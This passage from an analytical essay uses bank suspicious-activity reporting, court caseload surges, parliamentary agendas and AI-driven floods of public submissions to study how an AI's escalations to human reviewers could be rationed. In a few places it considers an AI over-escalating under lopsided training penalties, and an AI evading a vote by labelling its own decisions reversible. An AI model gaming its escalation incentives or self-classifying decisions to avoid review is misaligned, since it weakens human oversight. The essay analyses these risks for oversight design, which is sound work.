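More surprisingly, the model implies that fines should fall as laundering becomes more harmful. When the harm rises, the government investigates more, so a bank that stays silent is more likely to be caught. If the harm in the example rose by half, the highest safe fine would drop from $6.6 million to $4.4 million. A $5 million fine that had worked well would then make the bank report everything. Takáts argues that the US government made this mistake when it increased fines under the Patriot Act after the attacks of September 11, 2001.

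His other remedy is a fee for each report. Each extra report makes the others less informative, but the bank that files it doesn't bear that loss. In the example, a $50 fee would double the cost of a report and raise the highest safe fine to $13.3 million. The government could return the money to the industry as a whole without weakening the incentive, since a bank that filed more would still pay more.

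A fee matters most when reports are cheap to produce. Suppose software cuts the cost of a report to $1 but a check still costs $10. The bank will check transfers only if the fine exceeds about $167,000, but with any fine above about $133,000, it will report every transfer it has checked. No fine therefore produces selective reporting. Takáts warned in 2006 that new technology would probably lower reporting costs.

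### Did more reports lead to fewer prosecutions?

Takáts compared the model with US records. Fines and restitution rose sixfold between 1996 and 2001. Reports from banks and similar institutions grew by about 20,000 a year from 1997 to 2000 and by about 45,000 a year from 2001 to 2004. Money-laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined. In 2005, FinCEN said it feared that banks were learning to file reports "regardless of whether the conduct or transaction identified is suspicious".

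The model predicts this pattern, but it could have other causes. Prosecutions peaked before the Patriot Act and before 2002, when FinCEN issued its first fines for failing to file these reports. Investigators may have moved to other work after the 2001 attacks. The prosecution figures also count only cases in which laundering was the most serious offence, so they leave out reports that helped to convict someone of a worse crime. FinCEN's complaint is better evidence that banks were filing defensively, though it does not show how much harm this did.

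Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019) later found less cause for concern in Italy. In *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting*, they compared what banks filed before and after inspections. Inspections led banks to file more reports, and the increase was not limited to low-quality ones. This is consistent with Takáts's model, in which pressure improves reporting until it passes the upper limit, and suggests that the inspections had not pushed Italian banks past that limit.

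### Reports as a queue and reports as a library

US institutions filed 4.3 million suspicious-activity reports in the 2022 financial year and 4.8 million in 2025, or about 13,000 a day. FinCEN imposed more than $1.3 billion in penalties in 2025. Nobody could investigate 13,000 new suspicions a day, but investigators often search the reports for the name of someone they already suspect. Government users ran more than 63.9 million searches of FinCEN's data in 2025.

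Figures from the US tax authority's criminal investigators show how different the two uses are. In 88.6% of the cases they opened in 2025, FinCEN held at least one report associated with the main subject, but only 11.7% of their investigations began with a report. Both figures include other kinds of report, such as those on large cash transactions. Takáts's model covers the use of reports to decide whom to investigate. A growing database is much less of a problem for someone searching for a particular name, because they don't have to read the other reports.

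The same distinction is useful for an AI. It can record every doubtful decision in a log that people search when they need to, and escalate only a few. The log takes up nobody's attention until someone opens it, but it can't replace escalation when a person has to decide before the AI acts.

Britain separates these uses to some extent. The National Crime Agency sends the most sensitive reports for investigation and makes most of the others available to law enforcement bodies. In the year to March 2025, about one in 15 of the country's reports (57,666 of 866,616) was a request for consent, in which a firm asks whether it may go ahead with a transaction it suspects, according to the IPA's *UKFIU SARs Annual Report 2024-25 and updated SARs guidance* (2026). CILEx Regulation's *UKFIU SARs Annual Report 2025* (2026) puts the average time for a decision at 2.8 days. The agency would need far more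 staff or time if it had to answer every report.

The reports have some value. The UK government's *Economic crime plan 2 outcomes progress report* found that they helped deny criminals £230.4 million of assets in the financial year ending 2023, or 36% of the total. That figure does not show how much investigators would have recovered without them, or whether they needed so many reports.

US regulators are moving towards Takáts's first remedy. In April, FinCEN (2026) proposed a rule that would let banks concentrate on higher-risk activity. FinCEN accepts in the proposal that even an effective programme will miss some illicit transactions, according to JD Supra's *FinCEN’s Proposed AML Regime Changes Focus on Results Not Paper*. Banking regulators would also have to consult FinCEN before taking major enforcement action. In July, the Federal Reserve proposed to emphasise "systemic" flaws over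 "isolated" ones, as Campbell (2026) reported in *Fed proposal calls for higher threshold for BSA/AML citation*.

FinCEN's overhaul was still a proposal in October, when Haque (2026), in *Banks want AML data upgrade to complement US regulatory reform*, described a debate about whether it would make supervision smarter or weaker. According to the consultancy K2 Integrity, the rule would not change the requirements for suspicious-activity reports. A needless report would therefore still cost a bank only the money spent producing it.

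### When a ranking restores the information

In Takáts's model, the government chooses how much to investigate, but many reviewers have a fixed capacity. Suppose 10 of a bank's 1,000 transactions are criminal and the authority can examine 20. If the bank sends only 20 transactions, including eight of the criminal ones, the authority finds all eight. If the bank sends all 1,000 in no particular order, the authority can only pick 20 at random, and it expects to find 20 × 10/1,000 = 0.2 crimes, one-fortieth as many for the same amount of work.

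Now suppose the bank sends all 1,000 but ranks them, with the same 20 at the top. The authority examines those 20 and again finds eight. Ranking them all has an advantage over sending only 20, because the bank doesn't need to know the authority's capacity. If the authority gains the staff to examine 40, it can continue down the list.

The ranking has to be fine enough to match that capacity. If the bank only labels transactions "high" or "low", and 100 labelled "high" contain nine of the crimes, examining 20 of those at random finds 1.8 on average. That is much better than 0.2 but far short of eight. Sorting must also take little human time, because the ranking saves no time if an official has to read all 1,000 reports to learn how the bank ranked them.

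The bank also needs a reason to rank honestly. If the government fines it for every crime it ranked low, the bank will label everything "high", and the authority will be back to finding 0.2. Limiting the number of "high" labels prevents this. Alternatively, the bank could state a probability for each transaction and be charged according to the squared difference between that probability and the outcome, counting a crime as 1 and an innocent transaction as 0. For a transaction with a 40% chance of being criminal, stating 0.4 gives an average charge of 0.24, while stating 1 gives 0.60 and stating 0 gives 0.40, so the bank pays least on average by stating its actual estimate. Stated probabilities also let the authority compare transactions from different banks, which it can't do with separate rankings.

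However, the authority learns the outcome only for transactions it examines. If it always examines the top 20, the bank can give a careless low score without anyone finding out. The authority could use two of its 20 examinations on transactions chosen at random from the other 980. But those 980 contain only two crimes, so the random checks would find one about every 245 batches. To test low scores in a reasonable time, the authority would have to pool the results of many batches.

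### An AI penalised only for failing to escalate

Developers would recreate the bank's incentives if they penalized an AI in training for each harmful action it failed to escalate but not for needless questions. The AI loses almost nothing by asking, so r is close to zero. Even a tiny chance of a penalty then makes asking worthwhile, and a larger penalty would not make the AI more selective.

Charging the AI the shadow price for each escalation would reduce the number of questions, but wouldn't by itself make the AI choose the right cases. An AI penalised only for its own mistakes ranks cases by the expected cost of deciding them itself and ignores the chance that people will also get them wrong. Of the five invented cases at the start, it would send C and E, with expected costs of 10 and 5, even though reviewing E gains nothing. It would choose the best pair, C and B, only if its training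 also counted the mistakes people make on the cases it sends them.

Takáts assumes that nobody can later reconstruct what the bank knew when it decided. An AI system has an advantage here because it can store its risk estimate before deciding whether to escalate, so an auditor can check whether the ranking it sent matched that estimate. The check would not reveal whether training had already distorted the estimate.

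### How the immigration backlog moved to the courts

Too many reports can make each report less informative. A surge in one kind of case can also harm people with unrelated cases if the same reviewers handle both. In *Lightened Scrutiny*, Huang (2011) found evidence of this in the US federal courts.

The Board of Immigration Appeals, part of the Justice Department, reviews the decisions of immigration judges. In February 2002, the Attorney General promised to clear its backlog of about 56,000 cases. The next month, the Board extended a "streamlined" procedure to all asylum and deportation appeals, which made up most of its work. One member, instead of three, now normally decided each appeal and could uphold a ruling without writing an opinion.

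The Board's output doubled almost immediately. More of its decisions upheld deportation, and over half were summary orders without an explanation. An unexplained order gives the person facing deportation no evidence that anyone examined the case, even if a Board member did. People appealed a much larger share of the decisions to the federal courts. Nobody in charge of the change seems to have foreseen that these two increases would multiply. If the Board decides twice as many cases and people appeal twice as large a share, the courts receive four times as many appeals.

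Federal appeals courts must act on every appeal they receive, and Congress had not created a new appellate judgeship since 1990. Most of the appeals went to two of the regional courts, known as circuits. About three-quarters of the people in the surge had first gone before an immigration judge in the Second Circuit, which covers New York, Connecticut and Vermont, or the Ninth, which covers California and other western states. Each court's caseload rose by more than 40%. "Overnight we had 14,000 more cases," said Barry Silverman, a Ninth Circuit judge.

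### Fewer reversals in unrelated cases

Some judges had long suspected that heavy caseloads made appeals courts more willing to accept lower courts' rulings. This was hard to test because a growing caseload may also contain weaker appeals, which would lower the reversal rate even if judges were just as careful as before.

Huang avoided this problem by leaving out the immigration appeals and studying civil appeals, such as disputes over contracts, copyright and civil rights. These came from the federal district courts, which the immigration cases bypassed, so the surge could affect them mainly by taking up the appeals courts' time. Huang used nine other circuits, which received far fewer of the extra cases, as a comparison group. The data ran from late 1997 to late 2005. Huang counted a ruling as reversed if the appeals court undid at least part of it or sent the case back.

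Before the surge, the Second Circuit reversed about 10% of civil appeals and the Ninth about 13%. The table shows Huang's estimates of how far the surge had lowered those rates after three years. Where it gives two figures, they reflect different assumptions about how quickly the surge took effect.

| Civil appeals included | Second Circuit, fall in percentage points | Ninth Circuit, fall in percentage points |
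|---|---|---|
| All | 3.8 | 3.9–4.2 |
| Everyone had a lawyer | 4.8–5.1 | 4.5–4.7 |
| Everyone had a lawyer and the federal government was not involved | 6.0–6.7 | 3.6–4.0 |

Rates in the comparison circuits stayed roughly flat. Few appeals succeed to begin with, so a four-point fall is large in relative terms. Of every 1,000 civil appeals in the Second Circuit, about 100 would have succeeded at least in part before the surge, and about 62 three years into it. More than a third of the appellants who would have won before the surge therefore seem to have lost because of it.

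### Could something else explain the fall?

The number of civil appeals filed declined as smoothly in the two flooded circuits as elsewhere, which is evidence against a simultaneous change in the mix of cases. When Huang excluded appeals by people without lawyers, which get special handling, the fall in reversals was at least as large as before in the Second Circuit and about the same in the Ninth. Reversals also fell in cases that did not involve the federal government, so government lawyers being too busy with immigration cases to work normally on civil ones is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

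The 2001 attacks are an unlikely cause. Their direct effects on the courts should have faded, but the fall in reversals grew over time. The Third Circuit, next to the Second and similar in size, showed no such fall.

New judges with different politics could also have changed the results. An earlier crisis in the Second Circuit helps to rule this out. From 1996 to early 1998, five of its 13 seats became vacant, and the Senate left them unfilled. Reversals dropped, then recovered sharply after four new judges arrived in the second half of 1998. Four of the five departing judges were Republican appointees, and a Democratic president appointed all the new ones, so the departures and the arrivals both moved the court in the same political direction. The number of judges explains both the fall and the rise in reversals much better.

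The study covers only 11 circuits, and the surge hit just two, so the usual statistical methods probably overstate the precision of its estimates. Courts under pressure may also have postponed difficult appeals, so some of the missing reversals might have come after the data ended. Still, the two episodes together are good evidence that overload changed who won.

Huang's data can't show whether the courts made more mistakes. An appeals court's main advantage over a trial judge may be that it has more time to think. If it loses that time, accepting more of the trial judge's rulings can be sensible, because a hurried reversal may introduce an error. But affirming a ruling is usually quicker than reversing it, and a busy court may affirm for that reason alone. The data can't distinguish between these explanations because they don't identify individual judges or record how the judges reached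 their decisions.

Either way, the change was hard to notice. Courts state how closely they will examine each kind of ruling, but the Second Circuit could state the same standard in a busy year as in a quiet one and still examine rulings less closely. Huang calls the resulting differences between circuits "silent splits". The Supreme Court is unlikely to detect them because it looks for disagreements in what lower courts write. An organisation that studied only the cases its AI had escalated could miss similar damage to its reviewers' other work, so it should also track how often reviewers object in categories where neither the volume nor the kind of case has changed.

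### Keeping a flood away from other cases

In October 2005, the Second Circuit created a separate track for immigration appeals, with no oral argument by default. One of its judges, Jon Newman, reluctantly proposed a national court for such appeals, which would borrow more or fewer judges from the circuits as the caseload changed. Krishnan (2025) has since discussed a permanent federal appeals court for immigration cases alone. Huang points out that borrowing judges leaves gaps in the courts that lend them, so the busiest circuits should lend the fewest. He also questions whether the cases that cause the surge are always the best ones to divert, since another large category may be easier to handle by a shorter procedure.

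A team that reviews an AI's decisions can protect its other work by reserving time for that work. Suppose the team can review 20 cases a day and reserves eight slots for customers' complaints. If the AI's escalations triple, eight complaints can still get a proper review. On a day with only five complaints, the team can use the other three slots for the AI's escalations. Without reserved slots, an AI that compared its escalations only with each other could fill all 20, even if every complaint would benefit more from review than the escalations would.

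## How legislatures ration their agenda: Congress and Westminster

A legislature can leave most proposals undecided, as the US Congress and the UK Parliament do, whereas the overloaded appeals courts had to rule on every appeal they received. A legislature's agenda, meaning the matters it takes up, includes only a small fraction of what its members propose.

A legislature's committees can study different bills in parallel, but the full chamber takes one matter at a time. Adding committees would therefore get more bills ready for the chamber without giving it more hours to consider them. A bill also normally has to pass two chambers, so it has to wait for time in both.

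### How much gets through

The table covers most of the current Congress, from January to November 2025 and from January to August 2026. Its figures come from the Congressional Record's *Résumé of Congressional Activity* (2025, 2026). A committee "reports" a bill by sending it to the full chamber.

| | House, 2025 | Senate, 2025 | House, 2026 | Senate, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Days in session | 150 | 185 | 113 | 128 |
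| Hours in session | 505 | 1,180 | 378 | 664 |
| Bills introduced | 6,317 | 3,264 | 3,265 | 1,804 |
| Bills reported by committees | 339 | 197 | 323 | 160 |
| Bills passed | 307 | 93 | 312 | 97 |
| Measures waiting on the calendar at the end | 181 | 210 | 160 | 403 |

House members introduced 9,582 bills over the two periods. House committees reported 662 House bills, about 7%, and the House passed 588. Most bills fail in committee, usually because nobody schedules them. The next large drop is in the Senate, which passed only 44 House bills. Some of the others will have become law inside larger bills, and some may still pass. But the number of measures waiting on the Senate's calendar nearly doubled in nine months.

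If the House had divided its 2026 floor time equally among the bills its members introduced that year, each would have had about seven minutes. Counting the days in session overstates the time available, because the House averaged three hours and 20 minutes a day and, according to the Congressional Record's *Daily Digest* (2026), the Senate's sitting on November 5 lasted 29 seconds.

The Office of the Federal Register's *Public Laws* (2026) lists 149 laws from this Congress by November 23, roughly one for every hundred bills introduced. Of the 77 from the second session, 54 are one or two pages long, and many rename a building or transfer land. Two spending acts and a housing act make up 78% of the pages. The number of laws is therefore a poor measure of how much Congress can consider. That number can also change quickly. The ABA Journal's *Report from Governmental Affairs* counts 68 bills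 signed in 2025, compared with 30 in the first session of the previous Congress.

Westminster passes fewer laws. The MP Valerie Vaz (2026) counted 50 Acts in the session from July 2024 to April 2026, plus several more on its last day. An unofficial list by Westminster Brief contains 621 bills, though some seem to be from an earlier session. The Financial Times found that the Commons sat for an average of seven hours and nine minutes a day in the 2023–24 session, the shortest average since 1997. Between 1979 and 1993, it sat for an average of 166 days a year (Hansard, *HC Deb 13 December 1993 vol 234 cc499-500W*, 1993). At the 2023–24 daily average, even 140 sitting days would come to 1,000 hours, about twice the US House's total for the first eleven months of 2025.

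### Long neglect, then a large correction

Jones and Baumgartner (2005) argue in *The Politics of Attention* that a legislature's attention does not shift steadily as problems grow or shrink, as it would if the legislature ranked matters by the gain from considering them. They think governments have no shortage of information, and write that in American politics "winnowing through it is more of a problem than finding more of it".

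In their account, small communities of officials, legislators and interest groups handle most subjects out of public view. Each community has a settled idea of what matters and filters out information that doesn't fit. Those who ran US farm policy, for example, once ignored the environmental effects of pesticides because they were trying to increase production. A neglected problem grows until it has to go on the main agenda. Many people then pay attention at once, and policy changes much more than the latest news alone would justify.

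Suppose the need for a programme grows by three points a year, and the legislature revisits its funding only when need exceeds spending by 30 points. Spending stays flat for nine years and jumps by 30 points in the tenth. Political scientists call this pattern punctuated equilibrium. Jones and Baumgartner think that all complex institutions behave this way, because people can attend to only a few things at once.

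To measure it, they and their colleagues sorted decades of hearings, laws, news stories and federal spending into a common set of topics. For spending, they calculated how much each category changed every year after inflation, then put all the changes into one chart. If budgets responded to many small, independent influences, the chart should look roughly like a bell curve. Instead it has a tall peak near zero, few medium-sized changes and more very large ones than a bell curve would produce. A statistic called kurtosis summarises this shape:

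kurtosis = average of (change − mean)⁴ / [average of (change − mean)²]²

A bell curve has a kurtosis of 3, and a distribution with many tiny changes and a few very large ones has a much higher kurtosis. Jones and Baumgartner also found that the pattern was stronger in budgets than at earlier stages, such as news coverage and hearings. They attribute the difference to the effort needed to get a decision through an institution, which holds back small changes and delays large ones.

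Political scientists disagree about how much the shape proves. Pooling different programmes can produce it without any neglect. Suppose changes in 90 programmes follow a bell curve with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 2%, and changes in ten others follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20%. Each programme alone has a kurtosis of 3, but the pooled changes have a kurtosis of about 25. Small programmes can also show huge percentage changes when little money is involved.

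A large change also isn't necessarily an overreaction, since a war or a banking collapse may require a large response. To show that a government overreacted, researchers need a separate measure of how serious the problem was. The budget data are therefore good evidence that policy changes in bursts, but weaker evidence that the bursts are too big.

### How many subjects committees can handle

Committees let a legislature work on many subjects at once. Lewallen, Theriault and Jones (2020), in *The Issue Dynamics of Congressional Capacity*, classified 21,830 congressional hearings from 1971 to 2010 into 20 subjects. One simple measure of how widely attention is spread is 1 divided by the sum of the squares of each subject's share of the hearings. It would be 20 if all 20 subjects had equal shares and 1 if every hearing were on the same subject. For these hearings it is about 14. That figure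 pools 40 years of hearings, which the researchers gathered committee by committee, so Congress may have covered fewer subjects in any one year.

Committees gathered less information at each hearing over time. The average hearing had 11 witnesses, but the number fell over the period on 16 of the 19 subjects analysed. On social welfare, it fell by about one witness per hearing with each two-year Congress. The share of hearings that examined a proposed solution fell on 12 subjects. Fewer witnesses need not mean worse information, since members can also learn from staff or written evidence. But a committee that rarely discusses solutions is less likely to find faults in a bill before it reaches the floor.

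Lewallen and colleagues describe a 2015 Senate bill against human trafficking that was about to be debated when Democrats noticed that it restricted spending on abortion services. The provision had been in the bill since its introduction two months earlier. The committee had held a hearing, but every witness supported the bill and none discussed its text in much detail. The Senate eventually passed it 99–0, after a dispute that also delayed the vote on a new attorney general. A proper committee examination would have saved time on the floor, where time is scarcer.

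### Who controls the agenda

In Congress, a committee's chair largely decides which bills get a hearing. Party leaders then decide what the House debates and which amendments it may consider. In the Senate, the majority leader schedules business, but opponents can use up days of floor time on one matter. At Westminster, the government controls most of the Commons' time but still runs short. *Legislative logjam* (Fox and Fowler, 2023) describes how the government extended a session in 2023 because so many of its bills were unfinished.

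Leaders do not control every subject that returns to the agenda. Many US laws give a programme money or legal powers only until a fixed date, so Congress has to renew them or let them lapse. The political scientists Scott Adler and John Wilkerson have argued that such deadlines set much of Congress's agenda. But Congress can meet a deadline without examining the programme. On April 18, 2026, it extended surveillance powers under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act until April 30. On April 30, it extended them again in a one-page law.

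Fast-track procedures save time on matters that few people oppose. The House can "suspend the rules", which limits debate to 40 minutes and bars amendments from the floor. Leaders choose which bills are handled this way, but passage requires a two-thirds majority, so a third of the members can stop a bill. Debates on uncontested bills can be much shorter than the limit. The Congressional Record's *Daily Digest* (2026) for January 20 lists several minor bills whose proceedings each took up two or three pages, or about ten minutes at the House's average of 14 pages an hour.

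The Senate goes further with military promotions, which it usually approves in long lists if no senator objects. In the first eleven months of 2025, it confirmed 19,061 of 19,177 military nominees (99.4%) and 311 of 563 people in the main category of civilian nominees. Spending five minutes on each military nominee would have taken about 1,600 hours, more than the Senate's entire time in session.

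Westminster reserves some time for members outside the government. Parallel Parliament's *Monday 8th June 2026* (2026) records that the Commons set aside 13 Fridays in the 2026–27 session for private members' bills, which individual members introduce. A ballot decides who gets the best chance of a debate. The ballot ignores a bill's importance, but it gives members no reason to exaggerate, unlike a system that rewards whoever claims the highest stakes.

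A good place in the ballot doesn't guarantee a decision. The bill to legalise assisted dying in England and Wales began as a private member's bill and passed the Commons. It fell at the end of the 2024–26 session because it ran out of time in the Lords, according to the Hansard Society's *The assisted dying bill*.

Delegation saves legislatures more time than any other device. A legislature passes a law that sets the main policy and lets ministers or agencies write the details. Congress can cancel an agency's rule by joint resolution, as it did in April 2026 with an order that had withdrawn federal land in Minnesota from certain uses. Such a resolution needs a place on the agenda of both chambers, so most rules take effect without a vote in Congress. The UK Parliament puts many more of its delegated laws through some form of approval.

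### Statutory instruments: approval in bulk

A statutory instrument is a law that a minister or another authorised body makes under powers granted by an Act. Most instruments that come before Parliament follow one of two procedures. Under the negative procedure, the minister signs the instrument and it stays law unless either House objects within 40 days. Under the affirmative procedure, the Commons has to approve the instrument, and usually the Lords does as well.

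*Statutory Instruments Dashboard 2023-24* (England, 2024) counted 459 instruments put before Parliament between November 2023 and early May 2024. The table covers the four main procedures. It excludes 12 instruments under other procedures and 22 that are missing from the published breakdown.

| Procedure | Instruments | What happens if Parliament does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Negative, already signed | 270 | It stays law |
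| Negative, draft | 12 | The minister can sign it into law |
| Affirmative, draft | 136 | It does not become law |
| Affirmative, already signed | 7 | It lapses, usually after 28 or 40 days |

Most instruments, then, count as approved if no one objects. An MP who objects can table a motion to annul one, but the government controls whether the Commons debates it. *Why MPs need our proposals to reform the delegated legislation system* (Fowler, 2023) reports that MPs tabled motions against 28 instruments under the negative procedure between December 2019 and March 2023, and that the Commons debated 11. The Leader of the Opposition had signed all but one of the motions debated.

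Affirmative instruments get a debate, but rarely in the main chamber. In England's figures, the Commons debated six instruments in the chamber and 154 in committees of 16 to 18 MPs. The party whips effectively choose the members, and the government effectively decides whether an instrument goes to a committee. A committee normally has up to 90 minutes for each instrument. The Commons has used committees to relieve the chamber for decades. The House of Commons' order *Standing Committee on Statutory Instruments* (1973) provided for "one or more" committees, so several instruments could be considered at once.

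The chamber could not do this work itself. Debating each of the 459 instruments for 90 minutes would take 689 hours, or about 96 sitting days of the length the Financial Times measured. At the old average of 166 sitting days a year, half a year has only 83. The Lords, which debated 37 instruments in its chamber and 122 in committee, is also short of time. In April 2026, one of its committees proposed limiting most chamber debates on instruments to 60 minutes and adding a weekly committee sitting of up to three hours, as Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 23rd April 2026* (2026) records. Westminster Brief's *Procedure and Privileges Committee* adds that the changes would be a trial, with a review in spring 2027.

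The yearly volume depends on which instruments are counted. A peer quoted in Parallel Parliament's *UK Constitution* put it at about 1,361 instruments and 10,000 pages in one recent year. The National Archives' totals for UK instruments fall from 2,781 in 2014 to 652 in 2016, which may reflect a change in counting. Many instruments, such as orders closing a road, never come before Parliament.

Parliament very rarely rejects an instrument, according to every source. Mitchell, in *The dangers of delegated legislation*, cites a 2016 lecture in which Igor Judge, a former head of the judiciary in England and Wales, said that Parliament had rejected 17 of 170,000 instruments since 1950, or one in 10,000. The Commons last rejected one in 1979. The government warned in Hansard's *HC Deb 06 March 2002 vol 632 cc23-5WA* (2002) that official lists of rejections might be incomplete. Excluding the instruments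 that Parliament had no chance to reject would raise the rate somewhat, but it would still be tiny.

### Is the approval empty?

Steve Baker, a Conservative politician, said that Parliament had become "a retrospective rubber stamp" during the Covid pandemic, when ministers issued more than 500 sets of regulations, including some that confined people to their homes. His criticism has some force even in normal times. UK Parliament's *Motion to consider the instrument approved (House of Commons)* explains that a committee votes only on whether it has "considered" an instrument, which can still go ahead if the committee votes no.

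The decision then returns to the chamber, which usually makes it without debate. On June 8, 2026, the Commons approved changes to sanctions on Syria in this way, seven weeks after the date on the regulations. The chamber can refuse an instrument but normally leaves the examination to MPs who have no power to refuse it, which makes rubber-stamping almost certain.

Parliament also has to accept or reject each instrument as a whole, so a member who dislikes one clause would have to defeat the entire instrument to remove it. The Study of Parliament Group (1996) argued that this discourages members from examining the details, because even the government cannot amend an instrument without withdrawing it and starting again.

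Defenders of the system can reply that a count of rejections leaves out the drafts that ministers change or drop because they expect to lose. If ministers predicted Parliament's reaction perfectly, Parliament would never reject anything, however much power it had. The average rejection rate is also a poor guide to how often Parliament rejects controversial instruments, because routine updates of fees and dates make up much of the total.

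There is some evidence that instruments change before approval. In England's figures, ministers withdrew seven of the 459 instruments (1.5%, about 150 times the historical rate of rejection) and resubmitted six. But England does not give the reasons, and ministers may have been correcting drafting errors. The Joint Committee on Statutory Instruments (2026) checks the technical quality of almost every instrument of general effect, so an instrument can change without anyone threatening to vote it down.

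A stronger example comes from 2015, when the Lords voted to delay cuts to tax credits, a benefit for people on low incomes. The government dropped the cuts, but it also asked Lord Strathclyde, one of its former leaders in the Lords, to review the chamber's powers. Strathclyde (2015) wrote that the convention against the Lords rejecting instruments, which dates from 1968, had been "stretched to breaking point". The threat of rejection was real, but the Lords risked losing the power by using it. The threat is weaker still in the Commons, where the government normally has a majority and controls the timetable.

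Most of the useful checking probably happens in a committee that reads instruments and decides which deserve the House's attention. UK Parliament's *Considered by the Secondary Legislation Scrutiny Committee (SLSC) (House of Lords)* lists 6,389 items that one such committee had considered by early 2026. The committee raised no concerns about 3,696 of them, or 58%, according to UK Parliament's *No comment by the Secondary Legislation Scrutiny Committee*, so it was not passing everything unread. The House may still do nothing about the committee's concerns.

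On this evidence, a Commons vote on an instrument is close to a formality, while the committees that read instruments are a real but limited check. The claim that fear of rejection improves most drafts is largely untested. To test it, researchers could compare early drafts with the versions ministers submit and ask officials why they made each change. Parliament could also choose a few instruments at random each session and give them a long debate and a free vote, in which parties do not tell members how to vote. If members rejected several, ordinary approvals would look much less reliable.

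### How few questions an AI could refer

Suppose an AI used across government could ask a legislature to settle policy questions, and each question needed five hours in the chamber. Ten questions a year would take 50 hours, or about 10% of the US House's time in the first eleven months of 2025. The House passed about 30 bills in an average 50 hours. At Westminster, a private members' Friday lasts about five hours, so the ten questions would fill ten of the 13 Fridays.

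Leaders would choose what to give up, probably starting with the business that matters least to them. That might be private members' bills or debates requested by the opposition, which are among the few items leaders don't choose themselves. The shadow price of a slot should include the value of whatever the legislature would otherwise have debated.

Ten referrals a year is therefore closer to an upper limit than a modest start, even before any surge in AI-written bills and amendments. If the AI made a million decisions a year, it could refer only one in 100,000, so it would have to choose questions whose answers settle many later cases, such as whether speed or privacy should come first in handling benefit claims.

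Committees could hold more debates. A weekly three-hour sitting, like the one proposed in the Lords, could fit three one-hour debates, or about 100 a year over 35 weeks. To make the committee's approval a real check, the legislature would have to let the committee refuse or amend a proposal, which Commons committees on statutory instruments cannot do. The legislature would also have to accept some members deciding for all.

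For the remaining decisions, the AI could follow something like the negative procedure, publishing each one and giving members a fixed period to object. The Commons' experience suggests that the right to object does little if the body that made the decision also controls whether anyone debates it. A set number of members should be able to force a debate without the consent of the AI's operator or the government department using it. Members would also need a small committee or staff to sort the decisions, since nobody could read a million of them.

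The legislature would still have to decide whether its silence counts as approval or refusal. If it counts as approval, an overloaded legislature approves whatever it has no time to read. If it counts as refusal, a backlog can stop an urgent payment or a flood warning. Silence could reasonably count as approval for decisions that are easy to reverse and harmful to delay, and as refusal for those that are hard to undo. Someone other than the AI should decide which category a decision belongs to, because an AI that could label its own decisions reversible could avoid the vote.

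## AI-written submissions to councils, parliaments and public offices

Legislatures, councils, courts and government offices have to accept whatever the public sends them, including planning comments, legal claims and complaints. The effort of writing used to keep the volume down, because anyone who objected to a building plan had to learn the rules and put together an argument. AI now does most of that work for the sender, but officials still need as long as before to read each submission.

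Effort also gave officials a rough sign of how much a sender cared. Suppose a plan affects 10,000 people, and the value each places on being heard is spread evenly between nothing and $100. Half of them write easily, so they will send a letter if being heard is worth more than $20 to them. The other half find official language hard and will write only if it is worth more than $90. Then 4,000 of the fluent half will write, but only 500 of the others. If AI reduces the effort so that the threshold falls to $10 for everybody, 4,500 people in each half will write.

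The office now has 9,000 letters to read instead of 4,500, and the average value that a writer places on being heard has dropped from about $64 to $55. This loses fairly little information, because effort was a poor signal of how much people cared. It also depended on education and free time. Before AI, 89% of the letters came from the fluent half, although the other half cared just as much. If everyone had found writing equally hard, at $90, effort would have been a much better signal and the loss would have been much larger, with the average dropping from $95 to $55.

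Unlike the banks in the crying-wolf model, these senders face no fine for staying silent. They write more simply because writing has become cheap.

### Eighty-four suspected floods

*Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) is the widest survey of the problem so far. It defines agentic flooding as what happens when AI agents cause a surge in the number or complexity of requests, and the surge substantially strains a public service. Its definition of an agent is broad enough to include an ordinary chatbot that can search the web.

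They looked at 13 areas of government, such as tax, immigration and freedom of information, in each of 12 countries. An AI model with web search proposed 2,288 services that might be affected. Further AI calls collected and criticised the evidence on nearly all of these, and Schmitz made the final decision on each. A service was included if AI could plausibly have made it easier to use, there was evidence that demand had changed, and officials or another reputable source had publicly attributed the change to AI. Eighty-four cases from 11 countries met all three conditions.

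In 87% of the cases, the surge in submissions came from AI models writing legally fluent text cheaply. A person almost always submitted the text and handled the rest of the process. The researchers found no sign yet of agents navigating government websites on their own in large numbers. But officials can recognise AI-written prose more easily than a form that an agent has filled in, so the survey may have missed some of these forms.

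The survey can't establish that AI caused any particular surge. Only 25 of the cases include figures for volume over time, and some of the increases began before the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. Schmitz and colleagues reply that any other explanation would require officials in many countries and services to have independently made the same mistake. This argument is partly persuasive, since government sources blamed AI in 58 of the 84 cases. But officials' judgements may not be very independent, because they read the same news about AI and an overstretched office has a reason to blame something external rather than its own poor planning.

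The researchers also recorded whether requests had become more numerous, more complex or both. Their totals imply the following division.

| What changed | Cases |
|---|---|
| Longer or more complex requests only | 34 |
| More requests only | 8 |
| Both | 42 |

A limit on the number of requests would therefore do little in 34 of the cases. Some letters to Germany's social courts, which hear disputes over benefits, were more than 4,000 pages long.

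Some of those courts largely blamed AI for a 55% rise in cases in 2025. Claimants now contest refusals more often when money is at stake, although Schmitz and colleagues found no evidence that AI has improved their chances. The extra cases still have value, because if the share of successful claims stayed the same, 55% more people would win benefits that the authorities had wrongly refused them.

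Most senders in the survey seem to have acted in good faith. Exceptions include people in Brazil who applied for disability benefit with AI-generated medical certificates, and organised campaigns in the United States that challenged other people's voter registrations in bulk.

### A go-kart track in Sydney

In March 2026, the City of Sydney was trying to recover 298 parking spaces from Hyper Karting, a go-kart track on the fifth level of a car park. The City had refused a two-year extension of the track's temporary approval because nearby grass parking was closing, according to Surry Hills News' *Hyper Karting in Moore Park Fights To Stay Open After Planning Knock-Back*. The operator asked for a formal review, which the City of Sydney's *Section 8.2 Review of Determination* lists for the Local Planning Panel on May 6.

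The operator also appealed for support on social media. RadicalxChange's *Building the Canals Before the Flood* reports that supporters, "aided by AI", made 3,682 submissions, almost all in favour of the track. The city's previous record for a development application was 800. The operator put the total at 345,000 words and said council staff would need 45 days to read them. RadicalxChange, an advocacy group, wants governments to expand their capacity to listen to the public.

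Those figures give an average of only 94 words per submission. At 250 words a minute, reading them all would take 23 hours, or about three working days. Spreading the work over 45 days would allow more than five minutes for each submission, which is plausible if staff must also log it, classify it and check for duplicates. An AI that summarised the text would save some of the three days of reading but little of the time spent on those other tasks.

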